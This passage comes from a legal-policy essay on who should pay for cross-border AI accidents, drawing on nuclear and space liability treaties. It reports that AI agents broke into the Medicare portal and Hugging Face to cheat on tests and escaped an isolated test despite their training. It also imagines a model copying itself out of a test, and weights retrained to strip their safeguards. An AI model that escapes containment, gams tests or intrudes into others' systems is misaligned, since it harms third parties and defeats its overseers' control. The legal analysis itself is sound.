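This works for a start-up, but some AI developers belong to enormous companies such as Alphabet, Google's owner, which has net assets of more than $200 billion. Under Trout's first piece of advice, Alphabet's cap would have to be higher than the level at which he thinks caps stop being useful. If the cap were $200 billion, an accident costing $300 billion would leave victims $100 billion short while Alphabet still had money. It is hard to know whether Alphabet would take fewer precautions because it would not have to pay that last $100 billion, and Trout says only that this is unlikely.

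A government could charge for the protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit. The arrangement has been cheap for taxpayers so far, but this doesn't show that the fees matched the risk, because there has been no large accident and even fees set too low would make a profit until one happened.

A better answer is to cap liability only for developers that meet set safety requirements. The industry pool also gives reactor owners a reason to care how the others run their plants, because each could owe $158 million for another owner's mistake. An AI pool would give OpenAI's competitors the same interest in how OpenAI tests its agents.

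### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers prefer losses that happen at random, have a knowable maximum and resemble past losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) assesses the AI cover now on sale against the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner's standard 1982 criteria for insurable risks. An AI catastrophe would do badly on several of them. Insurers have few past losses to study, and the developer knows far more than they do. The same model may also run in thousands of businesses, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims in a week. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* says there is so little evidence that neither buyers nor sellers of insurance know how to price these threats.

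Insurers offer only small amounts of AI cover in 2026. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times in October, says the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The $200 billion that Trout mentions is 4,000 times that limit. The head of Testudo, a British company that insures AI risks, says the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

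Insurers are also withdrawing from some of the risk. Verisk, whose standard policy wording much of the American industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year and is considering more for AI agents. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk insurers now carry is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Marsh, the largest broker, told insurers that exclusions would be a backward step and would cause more disputes. Ordinary American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but because Price-Anderson covers them. Businesses whose insurers exclude AI have no equivalent scheme.

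The early history of nuclear insurance is more reassuring than these figures suggest. Insurers had almost no record of reactor accidents in 1957 either. They agreed to risk a fixed amount, at first $50–65 million, and left the rest to the government, without solving the problem of how to price a catastrophe. Today's $500 million of cover is no larger after inflation. Private insurers have never offered nuclear plants enough cover for a disaster, and nearly all the growth in cover has come from making the industry insure itself.

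This suggests that a lack of private cover is no reason to reject compulsory insurance for AI, although insurance could then be only a small first layer. Allowing for inflation, Munich Re's $50 million is less than a tenth of what nuclear insurers put up in 1957. Catastrophe bonds might add more. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, the developer would pay investors a regular return, and the investors would lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happened. Regulators could require such bonds as a condition of a licence. However, investors would want a precise definition of the disaster, and an accident nobody had foreseen might not fit it.

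Even a small policy could make developers more careful if the insurer examined the company first. Insurers already do this to some extent, often testing a model in simulations before covering it. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, as quoted in an Institute for Law & AI post written in reply to them, think liability insurers are "unlikely to price coverage for AI safety risks" in ways that reduce those risks. They may be right on present figures, because an insurer with $50 million at stake has a much weaker reason to send in engineers than one with $500 million. That would change if the cover grew, or if competitors in a common pool did the inspecting.

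### Developer or deployer

For many AI systems, one company trains a model, another adapts it and builds it into a product, and a third may use that product. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot from a model that an American company, such as Meta, has released for public download. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, exclusive liability on the developer would make Meta pay for harm caused by a product it did not design and may not know about, while the chatbot firm would owe the victims nothing.

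Nuclear law does not obviously support channelling liability to AI developers. It channels claims to the company that runs the reactor and protects the company that designed it. The business running an AI system is the closest equivalent to a reactor's operator, and the developer looks more like a supplier. When OpenAI runs its own agents, as in the incidents of 2026, it is both developer and operator, so channelling claims to it is easy to defend. Trout's rule departs from the nuclear one when someone else runs the system.

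His reason is that the developer can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. The research he cites finds that users can do less about the danger as systems become more autonomous and as developers know more about them than users do. Tran also argues against choosing the deployer, since many small firms, especially in poorer countries, could not pay for a large accident or afford the insurance, whereas nuclear operators are mostly large businesses that can.

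There is a case for holding developers liable even when someone else misuses their system. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats civilian nuclear power as the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. It notes that nuclear operators can be liable when their own security was inadequate, and treats this as a precedent for AI. A developer would have little ground to object to liability if anyone could remove its model's safeguards in an afternoon, but a much stronger objection if a customer had spent months defeating good ones.

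The unfairness is limited because Trout's rule covers only Critical AI Occurrences. Ordinary law would normally still apply to bad advice from a chatbot, so a patient could still sue the local firm. For catastrophes, the treaty could let victims claim from the developer and then let the developer recover from a customer that had removed a safeguard or ignored a restriction. If that right of recovery depended on a contract, as it normally does in nuclear law, it would help a developer that sells access to its model but not one whose weights strangers have copied.

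### What could replace reactor capacity

The nuclear funds divide the bill between members mostly according to the power of their reactors. Engineers can measure this power, it hardly changes from year to year, and nobody can conceal a large power station. It is also a rough guide to how much harm an accident could do.

One possible substitute is the measure Trout uses for his fee, which he calls effective compute. It is the number of calculations used to train a model, multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the training methods use them. The factor, which a government agency would estimate, is needed because newer methods can produce an equally capable model from fewer calculations. An advantage of this measure is that developers need to count their calculations anyway.

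States could share the cost of a fund using the Brussels formula, with effective compute replacing reactor power at 65% of the weight and national income keeping the other 35%. A country with 25% of the group's income and 60% of its training compute would then pay just under 48% of the fund. But the members would have to agree on which state to count compute under. If an American company trained a model in a Norwegian data centre, Norway would probably object to paying for it, and it would make more sense to count the compute under the developer's home state.

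Training compute also doesn't measure how much a model is used after training. A reactor's capacity describes a running machine, whereas a developer might train a very large model and never release it, or train a smaller one and run a million copies. The fund could also count the compute that companies use to run their models, but that would be harder to check because the same chips are used for much other work.

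Any threshold will also affect what companies build. Under Price-Anderson, reactors below 100 megawatts are exempt from the industry pool. NuScale, an American reactor company, designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each, which would need no more than $74 million of liability insurance in total. AI developers could similarly train models just under a compute threshold, so governments would have to keep revising it as methods improved.

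Price-Anderson avoids much of this by charging every large reactor the same maximum. A flat charge is easy to administer, but it would be harsh on the smaller members of an AI pool. Dividing $15 billion among 95 reactors is manageable, but six AI developers raising the same sum would each owe $2.5 billion, which a company losing a few billion dollars a year might not have.

The United States has already struggled to divide nuclear compensation costs among companies without using reactor capacity as the basis. A 2007 law requires American suppliers of nuclear equipment to pay the country's contribution to the international fund under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, and the Department of Energy must write the formula for dividing it among them. In February 2025, more than 17 years later, the department was still working on the formula.

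## The case for relying on existing state duties and domestic law

An AI treaty would require governments to agree on far more than how some nuclear suppliers should divide a cost, and some lawyers' arguments suggest that victims could manage without one. Hardly anyone has proposed a state-liability treaty for AI, so there is little direct argument against one. The case for relying on existing law comes from writers who think it already covers AI accidents, or would with modest changes to domestic law.

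*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, disputes the common view that law must change as quickly as technology. Its argument has some force for treaties, which are hard to correct. If governments wrote a treaty on AI agents in 2027 and took as long to amend it as they took to amend the Paris Convention, the treaty would still describe 2027's agents in 2045.

### What due diligence requires

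In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines off the coast of Albania, and more than 40 sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned passing ships. Albania had to pay compensation for its own failure to warn.

The fullest recent account of the due diligence test is in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), which answers the General Assembly's questions about climate change. The court said that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states. The state needs laws, permits, inspectors and effective enforcement, and these must apply to private companies as well as public bodies.

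How much a state has to do depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, what scientists know, what technology is available, and how rich and well organised the state is. It can't wait for scientific certainty if there are plausible signs of danger. It also has to look for relevant information, assess the risks of major projects and sometimes consult its neighbours.

Some governments had told the court that they could not be responsible for what private companies emit. The court replied that the claim concerns the state's own failure to regulate, so a claimant does not have to attribute the company's conduct to the state. The same reasoning would remove the first obstacle in the Australian case, because Australia would have to show only that the United States had supervised OpenAI badly, not that OpenAI's acts were acts of the United States.

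All 15 judges of the International Court of Justice agreed on its climate opinion. The law firm Slaughter and May's briefing, *ICJ advisory opinion on States’ climate-related obligations*, notes that such opinions don't bind states but are highly persuasive. However, the opinion concerned damage to the environment, which doesn't include a hospital's computers. *Corfu Channel* is not limited to environmental damage, but it concerned a danger the government knew about.

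### Whether states must already regulate AI

An article in Just Security, an American law and policy site, argues that due diligence extends to AI. On this view, states should try to prevent harm from AI agents developed or deployed on their territory, whether through malfunction or misuse, and the duty protects companies and individuals abroad as well as governments. The article says that international law "arguably" imposes this duty, which fairly describes the present law.

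Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive a similar duty from the right to life. Governments must protect life as well as refrain from taking it. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters, so the threat does not have to come from a person.

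Druzin and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay if the harm could be serious or irreversible. Experts disagree about whether AI could end humanity, but few put the risk at zero. They conclude that states already have a duty to regulate AI development. Going by the human-rights cases, that duty would require states to license and supervise dangerous activities and provide a remedy when someone's right to life is violated.

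The weakest part of the argument is the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues accept that its exact meaning is unclear, and that lawyers disagree about whether it requires states to act or only allows them to. They favour a reading that would require developers to prove their systems are safe, but concede that it lacks sufficient international support. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof on the basis of the principle.

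The article is also about extinction, and a duty to prevent extinction does not establish who must replace a hospital's servers. Nobody's life was in danger when an agent got into the Medicare portal. Even where lives are at risk, foreigners may have nowhere to complain. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has said that states can answer for serious damage to people outside their territory. The European Court of Human Rights was much more restrictive in April 2024, when it refused to hear young Portuguese applicants' climate claims against 32 other countries. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the United Nations committee.

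### What a victim state would have to prove

If Australia asked the United States to pay for the Medicare intrusion, it would have to show that due diligence covers damage to computer systems, that significant harm was foreseeable, that the United States had failed to take a reasonable precaution, and that the precaution would have prevented the damage.

An Australian claim would face an immediate problem because the country's own prime minister called the breach minor in privacy terms. The date would also weaken the claim. The agent got into the portal four weeks before Hugging Face announced its own intrusion, so American officials could say that they had never heard of an AI agent breaking into a government website by itself. They could not use that defence for an accident in 2027. The court also said that due diligence may become more demanding as knowledge improves, so the incidents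 of 2026 have probably strengthened the next claim.

Australia would also struggle to say exactly what the United States should have done, as no treaty sets a standard for supervising AI companies. Luo (2026) suggests looking at the companies that rent out computing power, which can identify their customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access. A state might meet its duty partly by requiring them to do so. The measures required would depend on how severe and likely the harm was, what was known about it and how much control the provider had. Such measures would help most against anonymous customers. They would have helped less in the Medicare case, because the customer was OpenAI, which a cloud company would have had little reason to suspect. A rule requiring developers to monitor their own agents during tests would have been more useful.

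Australia could argue that the United States was not using all the means at its disposal because its government was trying to reduce the rules on AI. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* describes federal instructions to work towards a "minimally burdensome" national standard and to challenge state AI laws that conflict with it. The United States would answer that each government may choose its own means, and that one national standard may work better than 50 state standards.

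Australia would also need to prove causation. The court requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the state's failure and the damage, and it refused to presume one. Australia would have to show that OpenAI would probably have caught the agent in time if an American rule on monitoring had existed, and the best evidence is in OpenAI's logs. *Corfu Channel* offers some help. Britain could not investigate in Albanian waters, so the judges let it rely more freely on inference, although they did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. Australia could also ask only for a finding that the United States had broken its duty, since a state can be responsible without having caused any damage, but it would then get no compensation.

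It is unclear whether any court would hear the claim. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during the *Nicaragua* case, so Australia would need US consent or a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over such disputes.

### Accidents with several contributors

An AI accident may involve a developer in the United States, a data centre in Ireland and a careless customer in Brazil. If each government blames the others, the victim's government may get nothing. Climate change is a much harder version of this problem because every country contributes to it. In its climate opinion, the court said that an injured state may bring a claim against any state whose wrongful conduct contributed to the harm, without suing the rest. Other causes do not excuse a state from paying. If the Brazilian customer's agent damaged a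 Portuguese hospital, the United States could not defend itself simply by blaming Ireland.

Portugal might still recover only part of its loss from each government. The court cited an earlier case in which it said that responsibility for an injury with several causes should sometimes be divided among those who caused it. Under the Space Liability Convention, by contrast, Mongolia could collect the whole sum from the owner of either of two colliding satellites. The judges were also reassured that scientists can calculate each country's share of greenhouse gas emissions. No comparable record exists for AI, and a data centre's share of an accident cannot be measured in tonnes as emissions can.

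### Strict liability in national courts

Since due diligence rarely leads to payment, most victims would do better to sue the company. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, points out an odd gap in American law. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had hired and trained them, because employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit on the job. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival.

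AI agents are not employees, and the law does not treat them as capable of wrongdoing. Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that people at OpenAI were careless. Weil thinks Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI relaxed the models' safeguards, but he isn't sure that this was unreasonable, given what the company knew and the value of the test.

Weil also thinks that negligence law is too narrow. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether she was speeding or texting, not whether she needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that ran the usual tests would probably win in court, even if the sensible decision was not to run the model at all. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, the rule for activities that stay dangerous even when people are careful, to the most advanced AI. OpenAI's models, for example, broke out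 of an isolated test even though the company had forbidden such conduct and trained them not to do it.

Weil rejects the capped liability of American nuclear law because he wants developers to worry about the largest disasters. No company could pay for those, so he would have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a developer can pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, charging $10 billion for each near miss would cover the full cost. If there are only ten, the charges would total $100 billion, or 1% of the cost. Weil acknowledges that his approach is limited when near misses are rare.

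American courts may not go nearly that far. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten times the ordinary damages or more would be constitutional. If Hugging Face's clean-up had cost $2 million, punitive damages under Weil's method would usually be limited to less than $20 million.

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) applies the same legal doctrine to different defendants. Porcaro would let victims recover the full amount from either the company hosting the model or the person using it. That could help foreign victims, since a large cloud company is more likely than a start-up to have property in their country. Porcaro concedes that American courts have mostly applied the doctrine to injuries and damaged property. It would be easier to apply to a patient's death during a hospital shutdown than to the copying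 of files, although he thinks judges or state legislatures could extend it.

Legislators have begun to consider narrower rules. Weil reports that bills in Rhode Island and New York would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be wrongful if a human did it, unless a user or intermediary intended the conduct or was careless. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a paper for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Tsalidis (2026) proposes making developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable, but only for catastrophes.

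### The case against strict liability

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk oppose strict liability. They think dynamite is a poor comparison because everyone agrees on what it can do, while experts disagree about advanced AI. They also think it is unfair to punish a developer who took every available precaution, when nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's behaviour. The first objection has weakened since AI agents started breaking into other people's computers. The second leaves open why the hospital in Porto should bear the loss instead.

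A better argument for relying on existing law is that courts can judge carelessness in technical fields, as they already do with the help of experts in cases about chainsaw design and medical treatment. If the developer holds the evidence, the law can make it prove that it was careful. The Montreal Convention of 1999 does this for airlines. For a passenger's injury or death, the airline is strictly liable up to about 152,000 SDRs, and above that it must pay unless it shows that it was not negligent. A similar rule for AI would leave a careful developer with a defence, and a victim could start a case without understanding the developer's logs.

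Existing law may also be more effective than Weil suggests. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who says a court could infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light, without examining its software. A court might draw a similar inference from the presence of an AI agent inside a ministry's server. Scarcella and Merken (2026), in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, mention a California law that stops AI companies from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Fault should also become easier to prove as industry standards develop because, as the legal site Lawfare explains, courts generally treat ignoring such standards as strong evidence of negligence.

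Another objection is that a developer that pays for all the harm its models do, but earns only part of their benefit, may build fewer useful systems than society would want. Ramakrishnan weighs these wider benefits to society when comparing negligence with strict liability in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The argument is sound for a medical model that helps millions of people, but it justifies less leniency for hacking tests, because a developer could get the benefits of those tests without a connection to the open internet.

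Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, argues that adding a safety measure to an AI product can increase the developer's liability, because American law makes manufacturers strictly liable for products that malfunction. An ordinary safety device has a specification, such as the force at which an airbag must open, and it has not malfunctioned if it meets the specification and a passenger is hurt anyway. Developers often give an AI safety measure a goal instead, such as "do not crash", so every crash counts as a malfunction. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". A rule that made developers pay for damage whether or not they had added safeguards would avoid this problem, so his objection is more relevant to product liability than to a treaty like the 1972 Convention.

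Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, conclude that no single rule suits every AI harm and would use negligence, strict liability or special legislation depending on the setting. This is an argument against a treaty covering all AI damage, but a weaker one against a treaty limited to uncontrolled AI systems that cause serious damage abroad.

### What the European Union has done

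The European Commission took the fault-based approach in its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect that the member states and the European Parliament would agree on it. The failure of even this modest change suggests that it would be hard to agree on absolute liability worldwide.

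The EU's revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024 and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If the maker is outside the EU, victims can claim from the importer.

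The directive would help some of the victims in Porto. A patient injured by a defective AI system could claim compensation from a company in the EU. The hospital could not, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes property and data used for professional purposes. The directive also would not help much against an experimental model like the one that got into the Medicare portal, because a maker can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market.

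The directive also excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, so European governments have kept a separate treaty system for one dangerous technology alongside their general law on defective products.

### The reply from the treaty side

Tran argues that national liability rules are increasingly inadequate because companies build, host and use AI systems in different countries and the resulting harm crosses borders. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) also finds important gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the companies that develop the models.

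Claims based on fault can take a long time. Albania did not settle its *Corfu Channel* debt until the 1990s, more than 40 years after the judgment. Suing abroad can be just as discouraging. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, India sued the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. In 1986 the judge sent the case back to India, where the plant and most of the evidence were. India settled three years later for $470 million, about a seventh of what it had claimed. OpenAI's decisions were made in the United States, so an American judge would have less reason to turn Australian victims away, but the victims would still need American lawyers, and their case would still take several years.

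Victims could sue at home instead and seek to enforce the judgment in the developer's country. Weil accepts that this may fail if the company has few assets where the damage happened, and proposes treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is one such treaty. It binds Britain and most of the EU, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it. For accidents, the convention mainly covers physical injury and damage to tangible property, and the act that caused the harm must have taken place in the country where the victim sued. A British developer whose AI agent had wrecked files in Porto would argue that neither condition was met.

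A claimant who wins in court may still go unpaid if the company lacks the money. OpenAI could have paid for Hugging Face's losses, but a small developer could not pay for damage to a national health service. Weil would require companies to carry insurance once they start using a model internally, before its release. That would have covered the tests of 2026, but only up to the insured amount. The state would owe the rest under a rule like the 1972 Convention's.

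Domestic law is least useful when a government runs the AI system itself. Suppose a British ministry's defensive AI agent, run from London, shuts down the hospital in Porto by mistake. A Portuguese court would probably have to dismiss the hospital's claim, because states are normally immune from suit in each other's courts. There is an exception for injury and damage, but it usually requires the person responsible to have been in the country at the time. Weil adds that liability may not deter governments much, because officials respond more to political pressure than to financial cost. But if Britain had agreed by treaty to compensate Portugal, its immunity in Portuguese courts would not block the claim, because Portugal would claim from Britain directly.

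## Which state would answer for software that has been copied

In that example Portugal would know which government to claim from, because a British ministry ran the agent from London. Once somebody has copied a model, it is much harder to say which state should pay. Liability depends on a launch under the space treaty and on an installation under the nuclear treaties. Both rules work because a satellite or a fuel rod can be in only one place at a time. But a company can train a model in one country and run it in another, and anyone who gets the weights can run as many copies as their computers can handle.

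Tran contrasts this with cloud computing. Cloud services also cross borders, but a customer whose service fails has a contract with a provider it can identify. A fault in an AI model can reappear in every product other companies have built from that model, and some of those companies will be in countries with little ability to check AI systems.

### A stolen model

Suppose a British company trains a model in Britain and stores the weights on servers in Ireland, where its staff are still testing it. Thieves copy the weights to rented servers in Brazil and set the copies to collect passwords to sell. One copy goes beyond this and gets into the computers of six Portuguese hospitals, where it deletes patient records. The thieves don't know how to stop it. The original keeps working normally in Ireland.

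No treaty covers this today. If all four countries had joined an AI treaty that copied the 1972 Convention but replaced "space object" with "model", Portugal would need to identify a launching state. Which states qualified would depend on what counts as launching a model.

If the launch happens when the company finishes training the model and first switches it on, Britain is the launching state. If it happens when the company starts running the model on its servers, Ireland provided the territory, and Britain might also count as a launching state because it is the company's home state. If every new copy is a new launch, Brazil provided the territory for the copy that did the damage, even though no Brazilian official knew about it. The thieves' own country might also be liable if the treaty treated a private launch as an act of the home state, as most writers do for rockets launched from the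 high seas.

The rest of the definition, which covers states that procure a launch or provide the facility for it, makes no other state liable in this case. Nobody commissioned this model, but if the Danish health ministry had, Denmark might owe Portugal compensation for the damage done by the thieves' copy. A state that owns a launch site is a launching state even if the site is outside its territory, and the nearest equivalent would be a government data centre abroad. Countries that made the chips would owe nothing, because supplying parts for a rocket does not make a state a launching state.

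The treaty could allow all of these readings. Launching states are jointly and severally liable, so Portugal could then collect the whole sum from whichever government was easiest to deal with. But Ireland and Brazil would be liable for enormous damage because of some servers.

Launch is a good test of which state should answer for a rocket because that is when the danger to people abroad begins, other countries can see the launch, and the launching state loses its last chance to keep the rocket on the ground. With an AI model, these things happen at different times. The danger may begin during training, which nobody outside the company sees, and the last chance to prevent a theft comes when the company decides how to guard the weights.

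Another possibility is to treat copies like the fragments of a shattered satellite, for which the launching state still answers. Britain would then answer for every copy of the model. This is simple, but it would be harsher on Britain than the space rule is on a launching state. A satellite's fragments can't weigh more than the satellite did, and many eventually burn up. Ten thousand copies of a model can do far more damage than one, and people can train some of them to do things the original could not.

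### Sold and hijacked satellites

A launching state keeps that status even after it sells the satellite. Suppose Canada launches a satellite and sells it to Chile ten years later, and the Chilean controllers let it come down on a town in Bolivia. Bolivia can claim from Canada under the Convention, but not from Chile, which took no part in the launch. A prudent Canadian government would have made Chile agree in the sales contract to reimburse it.

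A hijacked satellite is a closer parallel to a stolen AI model. Sabotage by a third party does not excuse the launching state, which must pay even if hackers steered its satellite into a city. In 2018 hackers using computers in China got into systems that controlled American satellites and could have moved them.

The rule is flawed because it makes a state pay for a crash it did nothing to cause, while the hijacker may pay nothing. A hostile government could even prefer to use another country's satellite, because that country would have to pay for the damage. Under the law of naval warfare, by contrast, a state that captures an enemy ship takes over responsibility for it.

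However, a rule based on control gives victims nothing if nobody knows who the hijacker is, which is likely with competent hackers. The launching state can at least refuse to license a satellite with poor security. Britain could likewise have set a security standard for the company's model weights, which supports making Britain pay for the damage the stolen model causes.

The comparison becomes less convincing with time. A hijacked satellite can fall only once, but thieves can sell a stolen model to buyers who retrain it and sell it again. In 2045, Britain might still be paying for damage caused by later versions. The Convention would not prevent this, because its one-year deadline for claims does not run from the launch. That rule makes sense for satellites, since some stay in orbit for decades.

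A treaty could soften the rule by borrowing the Convention's approach to collisions in orbit, under which a launching state pays only if it was at fault. Britain would pay regardless of fault for damage done by the thieves' own copies, but for damage done by a version that others had substantially retrained, it would pay only if poor supervision had made the theft possible. In the second case, Portugal would have to prove how the theft happened, possibly years afterwards.

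### The nuclear rule applied to the stolen model

The nuclear conventions deal more fully with material that leaves its proper place. If the treaty followed them instead, with stored weights treated as nuclear fuel, the data centre in Ireland would be the installation, and Ireland would be the installation state because the data centre is there. It would not help Portugal that the company works under British authority. Under the original *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1963), the state that authorises an installation becomes the installation state only if the installation is in no country's territory.

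The operator would be whoever the Irish authorities had recognised as being in charge, which could be the cloud company or the developer. If it was the British developer, it would remain liable until another recognised operator took over, and theft doesn't make a thief a recognised operator. The developer would have to compensate the hospitals. Ireland would cover any shortfall up to the treaty amount, and Britain and Brazil would owe nothing.

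Ireland is the wrong guarantor because it has little power over a developer in Britain, and host states are generally poor defendants for the same reason. An AI treaty could correct this by treating the authorising state as the installation state, wherever the servers are. Britain would then have to require the company to carry insurance and would cover any shortfall.

The Paris Convention, in the consolidated text published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2023), has a rule that would work badly for stolen software. If nuclear material is inside another installation when it causes damage, the operators of its previous installations are not liable. This makes sense for lawful deliveries, since a Belgian fuel factory should not answer for fuel that is already in a Finnish reactor. But if the rented servers in Brazil counted as an installation, the rule could free the British developer from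 liability, and the hospitals might have nobody to sue because no state had recognised the thieves as operators. An AI treaty would need a rule that liability passes only to a recognised operator.

When nuclear material has been in several installations and is now outside all of them, the Paris Convention makes the operator of the last one liable, unless another operator has since taken charge of the material. Copying makes this rule hard to apply. Suppose the developer had also licensed the weights to a bank in Germany and a hospital group in Japan, and the thieves could have copied them from any of the three. Inspectors can trace stolen fuel by finding which store is short, but all three holders would still have their weights. Unless the developer had marked each licensee's version differently, the claimant might not be able to show whose security had failed.

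Channelling would also treat the thieves oddly, because the hospitals could not sue them at all. The developer could recover only from someone who intended the damage. These thieves wanted passwords and never meant to delete anything, so the developer might have no claim against them even if the police found them and they could pay. The amended Vienna Convention, set out in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Consolidated Text* (1997), allows a state that has paid out public money to share the operator's right of recovery, but Ireland's claim would have the same limit as the developer's. An AI treaty should allow recovery from anyone who deliberately stole the weights.

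Copying could also multiply what the developer owes. Nuclear liability limits apply to each incident, and the conventions treat a series of events "having the same origin" as a single incident. Suppose the stolen copies damage the Portuguese hospitals in March and a Chilean water company in June. If the theft is the common origin, all the victims share one fund, which the Portuguese claims might already have used up. If each attack is a separate incident, the developer must have another €700 million available for each one, and an insurer could not know how many times it might have to pay.

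### Handing over liability, and ending it

The Paris Convention lets liability for a shipment of nuclear fuel pass to another operator only if that operator has a direct economic interest in the material. This makes it harder for an operator to pay a company with few assets, in a country with low liability limits, to accept liability on paper. The sender must also give the carrier a certificate from its insurer that names the operator and states the amount and duration of the cover, the material and the route. A public authority must confirm on the certificate that the named company is an operator.

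Developers could use something similar when they license weights to other companies. If a British developer supplied its model to a Japanese hospital group to run on its own machines, the hospital group would take over liability for its copy at an agreed time, with Japanese insurance. Japan would then become the state that answers for that copy, and Portugal could find the liable company by asking for the certificate. The developer could not shift liability to a shell company that had no use for the model.

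One way to end liability is to set a deadline that runs from the theft, as the original Vienna Convention does for nuclear material. Victims normally have ten years from the accident to sue, but if the material was stolen, lost or abandoned, no claim can come later than 20 years after the theft or loss. If thieves took fuel in 2000 and it injured people in 2015, the victims would have until 2020 instead of 2025. People injured in 2021 would have no claim. The 1997 amendments removed this cut-off for the minority of parties that have accepted them. The Paris Convention doesn't have one either, and its limits run from the accident, so the operator may be liable however long after the theft an accident happens.

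A twenty-year cut-off would probably do little to protect an AI developer, since few people are likely to be running a 2027 model in 2047. A five-year cut-off might matter more, and there is a reasonable argument for it. By then other developers may have made models that can do as much damage, so the theft would make less difference to what criminals can do. People harmed by an old copy after the deadline would bear the loss. Governments could limit this by starting the period when the developer reports the theft, which would also give the developer a reason to report it quickly.

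### Published weights

Now suppose that the weights were not stolen, and the British company published them for anyone to download. A Brazilian firm trains its copy further, which removes the safeguards meant to stop it from hacking, and lets it act freely on the open internet as an experiment. The copy damages the same six hospitals.

Publishing a model's weights is the closest thing a developer does to a launch. The company chooses to do it, on a known date, and nobody can undo it. Under the space rule Britain would owe Portugal the full loss, and the Brazilian firm's changes would be no defence. The result for the company would be similar under nuclear law, because publishing weights is not a delivery to a recognised operator. The developer would have no contract with the Brazilian firm, and so no obvious way to recover its money. The earlier proposals for channelling claims to developers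 share this weakness.

A treaty on software would have a serious gap if it copied the rule that a sender's liability ends once its fuel is unloaded in a non-member country. Someone could download the weights in a non-member country and pass a copy to the Brazilian firm a minute later, and the hospitals might then lose their claim against the developer.

A state that had to pay for everything anyone did with a published model would probably forbid publication or almost never license it. This would benefit future victims and companies that sell access to their models without releasing the weights. It would hurt researchers who need to look inside a model, as well as small firms and countries that can't afford to train their own. Products like the Southeast Asian medical chatbot in Tran's example would become harder to build.

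But the hospitals would be worse off under a rule that developers owed nothing after publication. A developer that publishes a capable hacking model knows that somebody will remove the safeguards, possibly at very little cost. The Brazilian firm may not have enough money to compensate six hospitals, and Portugal would then have to rely on Brazil to pay.

A narrower rule could follow nuclear law. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may exclude small quantities of nuclear material that pose little risk, within limits set by the International Atomic Energy Agency's board. An AI treaty could similarly exempt models below a certain level of capability, which would probably cover most published ones. The threshold would need regular revision, since developers keep finding ways to make small models do more. Above it, the home state could be liable for a fixed number of years after publication.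 Anyone who retrained the model substantially could also become an operator, and their own state could be liable too. Portugal could then claim from Britain or Brazil, and those two governments could argue afterwards about how much each had contributed to the damage.

Governments would also have to decide whether the treaty covers models that developers have already published. If it did, some states would accept liability for copies that nobody can count or recall. If it did not, the hospitals' claim would depend on whether the model came out before the treaty took effect.

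### A model that copies itself

In the third version, the model finds a password during a test in Ireland, copies itself to a Brazilian company's servers and breaks into the hospitals from there, without anyone having stolen or published it. The published accounts of the 2026 incidents contain no such case, but it is the clearest example of a system escaping its developer.

The space rule works better here than in a case of theft, because there is no third party to blame, just as there was none when Cosmos 954 came down. The British company trained the model and chose to run the test, so there is a good argument for making Britain pay.

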